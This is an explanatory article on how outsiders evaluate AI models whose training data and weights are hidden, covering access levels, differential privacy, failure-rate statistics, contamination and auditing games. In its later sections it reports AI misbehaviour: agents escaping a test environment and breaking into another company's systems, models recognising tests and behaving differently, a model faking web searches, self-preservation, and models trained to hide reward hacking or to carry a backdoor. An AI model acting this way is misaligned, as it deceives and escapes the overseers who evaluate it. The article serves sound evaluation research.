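# Evaluating the behaviour of AI models whose training data no evaluator can see

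## Hidden data, hidden weights and what an evaluator can ask for

Evaluating an AI model means measuring how it behaves, for example how often its answers are right, which people it serves badly and whether it will help with something dangerous. A model acquires its behaviour in training, when a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. For many models now in use, outsiders are not allowed to read that data because it is personal, commercially valuable or secret. The developer, the organisation that trained the model and holds its weights, often withholds the weights as well.

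The evaluator, the person or body that judges the model, has to work mostly from the model's answers to questions, plus whatever the developer will say about the model and any further tests the two sides can agree to run. The evaluator can query the model from outside, try to infer from its answers what went into its training, or check the developer's privacy claims. If the developer cooperates, tests can also run inside secure hardware or under cryptographic proof, and many institutions can combine their private results into a total.

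### A keyboard, a sepsis alarm and a chatbot

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to correct errors and suggest the next word, and Google trains them partly on what people type. A data holder is any person, device or institution whose records go into training or testing, so the data holders here are the people typing. They may fear that someone at Google will read their messages, or that the model will memorise a phrase and offer it to a stranger. Xu and Zhang (2025), who work on these models at Google, list memorisation among the risks in *Synthetic and federated*. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest arrangement, in which phones encrypt their training data before uploading it, and only programs published in advance, running on special servers, can decrypt it. So Google holds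 the weights, but its engineers cannot read the training set. Google tested the new model without a list of test questions, by comparing it with the old one in a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Typing speed and users' corrections of the model's suggestions were about the same in both arms.

Keyboard developers also face legal constraints. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) reports that privacy rules had limited the training text for Microsoft's SwiftKey, another keyboard that learns from typing, to 2018 or earlier until the company adopted a formal privacy method.

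Hospitals hold their own test data. Epic Systems supplies them with record-keeping software and a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a leading cause of death among inpatients. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to the rest (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*). A hospital has good reason to test the model on its own patients' records and outcomes, since the model may fit other hospitals' patients better.

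The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above a patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Patel and colleagues pooled outside studies covering 922,754 patients and got 0.65. The second version did better when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that shared no patient data with one another. They found 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. But with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged at each site did not have sepsis.

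Patients and their doctors also fear that records collected for one purpose will be used for another. NHS England paused Foresight, a model trained on de-identified records of 57 million people, after doctors' bodies objected that nobody had told them it used family-practice data collected for COVID-19 research (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Official summaries of medical AI do little to help outsiders who cannot see the records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the summaries for 95.5% of the US-cleared devices it studied did not report the demographics of the patients in the developer's own tests.

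The developer of a commercial language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is the clearest example of a closed developer. It holds both the training corpus and the weights, while the evaluator holds the test questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list the reasons for hiding the corpus. Assembling one is expensive, and rivals would like to copy it. It may contain material that is private or illegal to share, including users' content from the company's other services. Secrecy can also shield a developer from copyright claims, though an evaluator has no reason to respect that motive. The evaluator, in turn, fears that the developer will record the test questions and train the next model on them.

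### What a score leaves open

An evaluator can study what a model does from its inputs and outputs. Explaining why the model does it means looking at the training process and the data, including which sources went in, what the developer filtered out and which people are missing. Hidden data blocks that explanation. It also makes the model's behaviour harder to evaluate, because the meaning of a score depends on how close the test was to the training data.

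Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of a unicorn. In 2023, Microsoft researchers showed that GPT-4 could draw one in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific documents, and offered this as a sign of general intelligence. The drawing is less striking given that enthusiasts have posted many TikZ animals online. GPT-4 may have adapted a pattern it had seen if its training data included many of these, but if there were none, it combined its knowledge of unicorns with its knowledge of TikZ. An evaluator can't determine which happened from the drawing alone. The general form of this problem is contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data and can inflate its score.

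Memorisation can harm people as well as distort a measurement. A model trained on patient records might reproduce one patient's history, which can look from outside like a good prediction about a typical patient. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) built tests meant to tell the two apart using queries alone, and validated them on a publicly available model.

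Models tend to do worse on inputs unlike those they trained on, so an evaluator who could read the training set would also know where to expect trouble. Without it, evaluators find the weak spots one at a time. In one study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the first Epic sepsis model's scores at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. A hospital could not know in advance where in that range its result would fall.

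An evaluator who had read all of a model's training data would still have to run the model to find out how it behaves. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings, and that these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

### Levels of access

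Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed terms from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and later authors have largely kept them. The paper also added two terms, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search by trial and error |
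| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each next word | More precise estimates from fewer queries; attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Runs any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights | Study of internal activations, fine-tuning (further training) to bring out dormant abilities |
| White-box | Full access to weights and activations | All of the above, with the freedom to copy the model |
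| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Checks on the data and on the developer's methods |

The last row describes a separate kind of access, since a person can have all of a model's weights and still have no access to the data behind it. Authors also define the access levels slightly differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper's group reserved it for higher levels. An evaluator who reports having "grey-box access" therefore needs to say what that included.

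Charnock and colleagues also divide disclosure of training data, often treated as all or nothing, into three levels. At the minimal level, a developer lists excluded topics and sources. Substantial disclosure adds proportions, such as how much of the corpus could serve both harmless and harmful ends, and how much of that material the filters missed. Comprehensive disclosure includes a quantitative breakdown of the corpus, an account of how the developer selected and cleaned it, and "controlled querying of datasets", which lets the evaluator query the data without taking a copy. They pair these levels with black-, grey- and white-box access to the model, and propose the three pairs as interpretations of "appropriate" access, a term that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses but leaves open.

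Evaluators usually get the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only query the leading developers' systems as black boxes, at the developer's discretion, and that access to training data is "currently highly limited". Competition is also making companies more restrictive about their data and model designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Evaluators also have little time. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

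Outside evaluators' access has changed little even after serious incidents. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

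### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators need more than a model's outputs. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the evaluator has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on that guess. It is easy to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in training). An evaluator who sees only outputs also cannot tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the test can patch the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) criticises current practice more sharply, as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe".

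*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, concludes from this view that any failure rate measured from outside is a lower bound on the true rate. That seems right for failures that the test inputs never provoke or that don't show in the output, but it is too strong as a general rule. If evaluators draw inputs at random from the cases that matter and can recognise a wrong answer, they can estimate from outputs alone how often the model is wrong on those cases, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

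Cen and Alur argue that every audit needs black-box access. Evidence from the trained model concerns the system people will use, whereas evidence from the training data or code concerns many possible systems. Black-box testing also exposes little of the developer's property, and it works before release and on situations that have not yet arisen. The same test can be used on models with different designs, and it is cheap to repeat, unlike an audit of human decision-makers. But they do not claim that black-box access is always sufficient. Queries cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and both often matter in law.

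So the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, but they disagree about how far to trust the answers an evaluator receives. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the developer connects the evaluator to the model that the public will get and passes on its real outputs. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer has a commercial motive to do otherwise, because the version that sells best may not be the one that scores best in an audit.

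Two years later, Cen, Goyal and Ho tested some of this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model the auditors could see, how many queries they got, and how large they were. In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. Auditors that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they had, but auditors improved when given more access to the model's internals.

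The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Detectors given 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer did better (AUROC 0.92) than detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no such view (0.90). Those given both 3,000 transcripts and the layer reached 0.98. With full access and all the data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

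More questions help an evaluator more than a look inside the model when the quantity being measured is defined by the outputs, such as a gap between averages, but they help very little when the outputs themselves may be false. The chance-level figure for detecting manipulation may not carry over to chatbots, because it comes from toy classifiers with five input features and a one-bit answer, and a paragraph of text gives an auditor much more to work with. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to training data, which they name as a possible extension, so their experiments don't measure how much that access would help an evaluator compared with more queries or a view of the weights.

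### When the evaluator has secrets too

Most proposals for deeper access try to protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this is half the problem. They give each side a set of things it wants to hide, P, and a set of things it needs from the other side, R. A privacy problem exists when one side needs something that the other wants to hide. It is a mutual privacy problem when this happens in both directions at once:

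P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

Developers keep a model's weights, design and training data secret, while evaluators mainly need to protect their test questions. If the questions leak into a later training set, the test stops measuring ability. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may also be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators may want to hide their scoring method too. Volkswagen knew the conditions of the official emissions test in detail, so it could program cars to recognise the test and run their pollution controls properly only then. An AI developer would not need its model to recognise a test, because the developer usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

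A developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and is not, for instance, trying to extract the model. It doesn't need the questions themselves, but watching the queries is the obvious way to get that assurance. When the evaluation runs through the developer's own servers, as it usually does, the developer can see every query. Some companies promise certain customers that they keep no records, but it is not clear that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, responded by testing OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping the fully private set away from commercial servers.

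One objection to evaluator secrecy is that the public has an interest in checking evaluators' work, and a secret test may be a bad test. Another is that developers can help more when they know what evaluators are doing. After one outside audit, staff at Anthropic said they could have made it more effective had they known more about the evaluators' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without publishing their questions, and that a developer can provide most of its help by giving more access and information up front. They concede that, under the second approach, evaluators will spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

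Their scheme has two parties, but the keyboard and hospital cases add a third, the data holder, whose secrets neither the developer nor the evaluator has the right to give away. Some tools can hide one party's material while a test runs. An enclave is hardware that encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden model or dataset without revealing it, so that its owner cannot swap it later. Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of many parties' numbers without revealing any individual number.

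### Differential privacy

All three tools leave a gap, because the result that comes out at the end can itself give someone away. If a hospital publishes its model's error rate on Monday and again on Tuesday, after adding one patient, the difference between the two figures concerns that patient alone. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a published result or a trained model. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as computing an average and adding noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

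Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

No result may be much more likely with a person's data than without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely it may be, and a smaller ε is stricter. The number δ (delta) allows for a tiny probability that this limit fails. If both are 0, a person's data make no difference to the result, so nothing can be learned from anyone's data.

Suppose a snoop knows everything about the dataset except whether one person is in it, and starts at even odds. Leaving δ aside, a result released with ε = 1 can raise the snoop's confidence to 73% at most. With ε = 10 the maximum is 99.995%, which is almost no limit. Engineers nonetheless accept such values. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes ε = 1 as a strong guarantee for machine learning models and ε = 10 as a reasonable one, provided δ is small, and Abouelenin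 and colleagues trained SwiftKey's model with a target ε of 14. Defenders of large values argue that the inequality covers the worst case and that real snoops know less and learn less, but the inequality does not prove the claim about real snoops.

The protection a quoted epsilon offers depends on what unit of data it covers and how many releases are made from the same data. Some SwiftKey users had contributed about 20 sentences and others 67,000. Hiding any single sentence would do little to protect the heaviest typists, so the engineers aimed to protect everything a user had contributed. Each new release from the same data adds to the total epsilon, so a careful organisation sets a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total across all releases, and stops when it reaches that limit.

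Noise reduces accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. On SwiftKey's smaller training set, the score for predicting the next word fell from 17.05 to 16.31 when the engineers applied differential privacy. The Gboard model in the live trial used about a third of its predecessor's privacy budget, by a related measure, and typing speed held steady.

A differential privacy guarantee protects individuals but does not protect a corpus as a trade secret, since a model is supposed to learn broad patterns in the data. A model can also satisfy the inequality and still be inaccurate or dangerous. "Differentially private auditing" can mean either testing whether a model's training satisfied the inequality, as its developer says, or publishing evaluation results through a procedure that satisfies it, so that the scores do not expose the people whose data went into the test.

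## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs by querying the model

Black-box access is enough to estimate how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The evaluator supplies test inputs and a rule for grading the answers, and gets a rate with a margin of error.

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how often a chatbot tells parents to give a child too much paracetamol. The evaluator first defines the behaviour narrowly enough for two graders to agree on it, for example "states a dose above the maximum for the child's weight". The evaluator then chooses an input distribution, which is a population of questions and the chance of drawing each one. The population might be questions that parents have really asked. The evaluator draws questions at random from this distribution, sends each in a fresh conversation under the settings the public gets, and grades the answers. If 12 of 1,000 answers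 give too high a dose, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

An estimated rate has to count the same unit as the claim it supports. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. On 4 of 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response that graders judged worse than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

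An evaluator also has to decide whether a claim covers only the questions asked or a larger population that they sample. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population has a wider uncertainty interval, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

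Grading errors distort the estimated failure rate most when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, the test will show a rate of about 1.1%, and ten of every eleven flagged answers will be harmless. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the confidence interval accounts only for random sampling variation. Many evaluators use a model judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs), but simpler graders also make mistakes. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used testing program marked about 30% of a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions wrong. To catch such errors, evaluators usually have people regrade a random sample of the answers, including ones the grader passed.

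### When the test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent queries all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no failures in n queries, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For a chatbot, 3,000 queries without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1%, which is 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require three million queries without a failure.

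Kaur calculated how often an unsafe model would pass such a test by luck. The smallest test in this table is the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. The second smallest is the size of the largest of eight test suites in the same paper.

| True failure rate | 520 queries | 2,100 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
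| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur disagrees with critics who have concluded from numbers like these that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For a failure that occurs once in 100 queries, Kaur argues, 299 clean results are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. A benchmark can therefore be good evidence about common failures even if it provides almost none about rare ones.

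These estimates assume that queries are independent, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

A skilled attacker can sometimes learn more from fewer trials. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable become nine times higher. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the attacker sends, and the 90% figure has to be measured by trying the method on a model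 known to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed.

Public reports often omit even the basic counts. In nine such reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean that there were no failures.

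### Forecasting failures too rare to see

One query might produce dangerous instructions once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, but an evaluator who tries each query once will probably get two refusals and see no difference between them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a query's chance of producing such instructions its elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

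They estimate the elicitation probability p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line. If 1/n is that fraction, then

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. They can then use a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst query among, say, 90,000. When forecasting for 100 times as many queries as they tested, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and about a third were underestimates, the more dangerous error.

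The method needs more than one answer per query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model, which requires grey-box access. With outputs alone, they had to sample each query at least 100 times. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This held in their experiments because the simulated deployments were larger batches from the same machine-generated pool, but it may not hold in practice, since real attackers change their approach when something fails.

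Importance sampling is another way to estimate how often rare outputs occur. The evaluator makes them more common, counts them, and corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no such output. However, the researchers altered the model's internal activations, which outsiders can't do without the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that outsiders can use, tested on ten open-weight models and two leading commercial ones. The tests estimated how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

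### Choosing the inputs

A confidence interval applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. If a model fails only on a kind of question that makes up a millionth of the test questions but most of real use, the evaluator will probably see no failures, even though the model will fail most of its users.

Test sets look different from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries, using two measures of text similarity. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 for similarity to one another, but about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. This difference matters less for tests of deliberate misuse, because the real queries were mostly ordinary and attackers may write prompts more like the benchmarks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do.

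Choosing inputs is even harder when the training data is hidden. If evaluators knew that the corpus contained few children's records, or little Bengali, they could draw extra questions from those areas and then weight the results by each area's share of real use. Without that knowledge they have to guess, and may end up with a precise estimate of a rate that few real users experience.

Developers have a better source of inputs in their records of past use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this source at OpenAI. They cut off each of a set of real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. When the real rate of a behaviour later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction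 of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

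Outsiders can try the same thing with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private records. They were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This gives evaluators without access to the developer's records a useful rough guide to common failures in chat. It doesn't help much with rare ones, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

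### Test questions in the training data

Even a well-chosen set of questions can give a misleading estimate if the model was trained on them. An evaluator with access to the training data could search it for the questions, although matching words would miss paraphrases. Otherwise, the evaluator can only look for signs of such training in the model's answers, as in membership inference, or use questions that are unlikely to be in the data. Training on the test questions can make a model look safer as well as more able, because it may learn to refuse the exact wording of published harmful requests but still answer the same requests in other words.

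Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on educational web pages mixed with copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The test set contains 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They included between 0 and 3,162 copies and kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so the copies replaced other text.

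Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum because the models had memorised the answers. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04% at every reported level of contamination. Memorised answers were also disrupted by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

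A single copy barely affected the models' scores but did affect the probabilities they assigned to the reference solutions. Almost all the contaminated models predicted these solutions better than a clean model would even with unlimited training, according to the researchers' extrapolation. So an evaluator who sees only whether each answer is right can miss contamination that the model's word probabilities would reveal.

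These numbers don't transfer directly to commercial models. The clean models could solve almost none of the problems, so we can't tell from the experiment how memory and real skill combine in a model that has both. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, and a benchmark is very unlikely to reach that share by accident. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, but larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

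Rewriting the questions is the easiest remedy, and the experiment shows that it can work well against word-for-word memorisation. It works less well if the corpus already contains paraphrases. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on translated test questions raised models' scores on the English originals. A rewritten question may also be harder than the original, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything.

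Evaluators can write new questions after a model's training ends, but they usually have to take the developer's word for that date. New questions may differ in difficulty from the old ones, which makes it hard to compare models over time. Once published, they may also end up in the next model's training data, which evaluators can avoid by keeping questions unpublished. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary programme in which organisations contribute unpublished datasets and developers submit models for testing in a closed environment, beginning with three image-analysis tasks. If the model stays on the developer's servers, evaluators have to send the questions there, where the developer can see them unless secure hardware hides them. A model that can search the web may also find published questions and their answers during the test.

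### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to identify test questions even if it has never seen them before. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test. The test transcripts were identifiable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 labelled replies to real conversations in the simulated deployment as evaluations about as rarely as it did real traffic.

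Models don't always say so when they notice they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, while the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Searching the transcripts only for such remarks would have suggested that the models were becoming less aware of being tested. Anthropic had already declined to publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios in its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

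A model's recognition that it is being tested can raise or lower the measured rate of a behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when that reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of safety. Inserting such reasoning by hand had the expected effect for 10 of 11 texts, which suggests that the reasoning helps cause the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) raises a similar concern that, in simulated computer systems, a model may act more recklessly if it believes nothing is real, or more carefully if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

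Not every experiment finds that test recognition hides bad behaviour. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed the internal signal of test recognition in two models, and neither showed more self-preserving behaviour. In one model, however, the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when they strengthened the signal and to 27.0% when they suppressed it, so the intervention may have disturbed the model in other ways. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) similarly warns that such interventions can directly change a model's tendency to refuse.

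Those experiments require access to a model's internals. An evaluator who can only query the model can make the tests look more like ordinary use, or send the same request with and without features typical of a test and compare the answers. A difference between the answers shows that the format affects them, but not that the model has recognised a test.

### Checking which model answers

Test results apply to the public only if the public gets the model the evaluator tested. A provider can save money by answering with an older or smaller model, or with a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely. Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect such a substitution. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), quantized models generally score close to the originals, and a provider can narrow the gap further by substituting only some of the time.

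Comparing whole distributions of answers works better. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the evaluator collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider's endpoint (the internet address that answers queries), and tests the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. The test uses a function k that measures how alike two answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which their characters match. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, it computes

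MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) lets an evaluator compare two sources using only the text of their answers. It is close to zero when the sources are the same, because answers then resemble each other as much across sources as within them. To see how large the MMD could be by chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute it each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ.

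For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer from the endpoint with answers from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The evaluator scores the answers using the trusted copy's word probabilities and ranks the endpoint's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of endpoint answers at one end of the ranking suggests a substitute. The researchers tested this method on quantized, fine-tuned and entirely different models.

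Honest providers differ in how they run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an evaluator who compares an endpoint with a single trusted copy can mistake these differences for cheating, and it requires a test to flag each honest endpoint no more than 10% of the time. It also considers a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. If 1% of requests go to the cheaper model, the evaluator needs about 300 queries to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one substitute answer, and many more to notice a pattern.

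Cen and Alur compare an audit's starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which the other side must disprove. These tests presume that the provider is honest, so a small test that finds nothing does not disprove that presumption, and it also adds little support for it.

An evaluator has no trusted copy of a closed model. The best substitute is to save answers from the evaluation and later compare them with answers from the public endpoint, collected through ordinary accounts so that the provider can't easily identify the evaluator's queries. A mismatch would show that something has changed, perhaps only a setting. A match would suggest that the public is getting the model the evaluator tested, at least on those prompts, but it would not confirm the developer's claims about how it was trained.

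## Finding behaviours the evaluator did not know to look for

An evaluator has to suspect that a chatbot might give unsafe doses of paracetamol before measuring how often it does. That hypothesis determines which questions to send and what counts as a bad answer. A model may also misbehave in ways nobody has thought of, and evaluators can't estimate the rate of a behaviour they haven't identified.

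Sending more questions doesn't make up for not knowing what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. A million ordinary questions would not reveal this behaviour if no user mentioned working there. If a few did, the evidence would be a handful of positive replies, which a grader looking for harmful content would pass.

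Evaluators can get ideas for what to test by reading a model's training data. Someone who found thousands of glowing replies to Anthropic staff in this model's training set would know to test how the model responds to staff. When the data is hidden, ideas have to come from the model's answers, from its internals if the evaluator can see them, or from experience with other models. Researchers use auditing games to compare these sources. In these games, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

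### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of people to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the Anthropic researchers built their model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places, and then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and avoid revealing that it did so.

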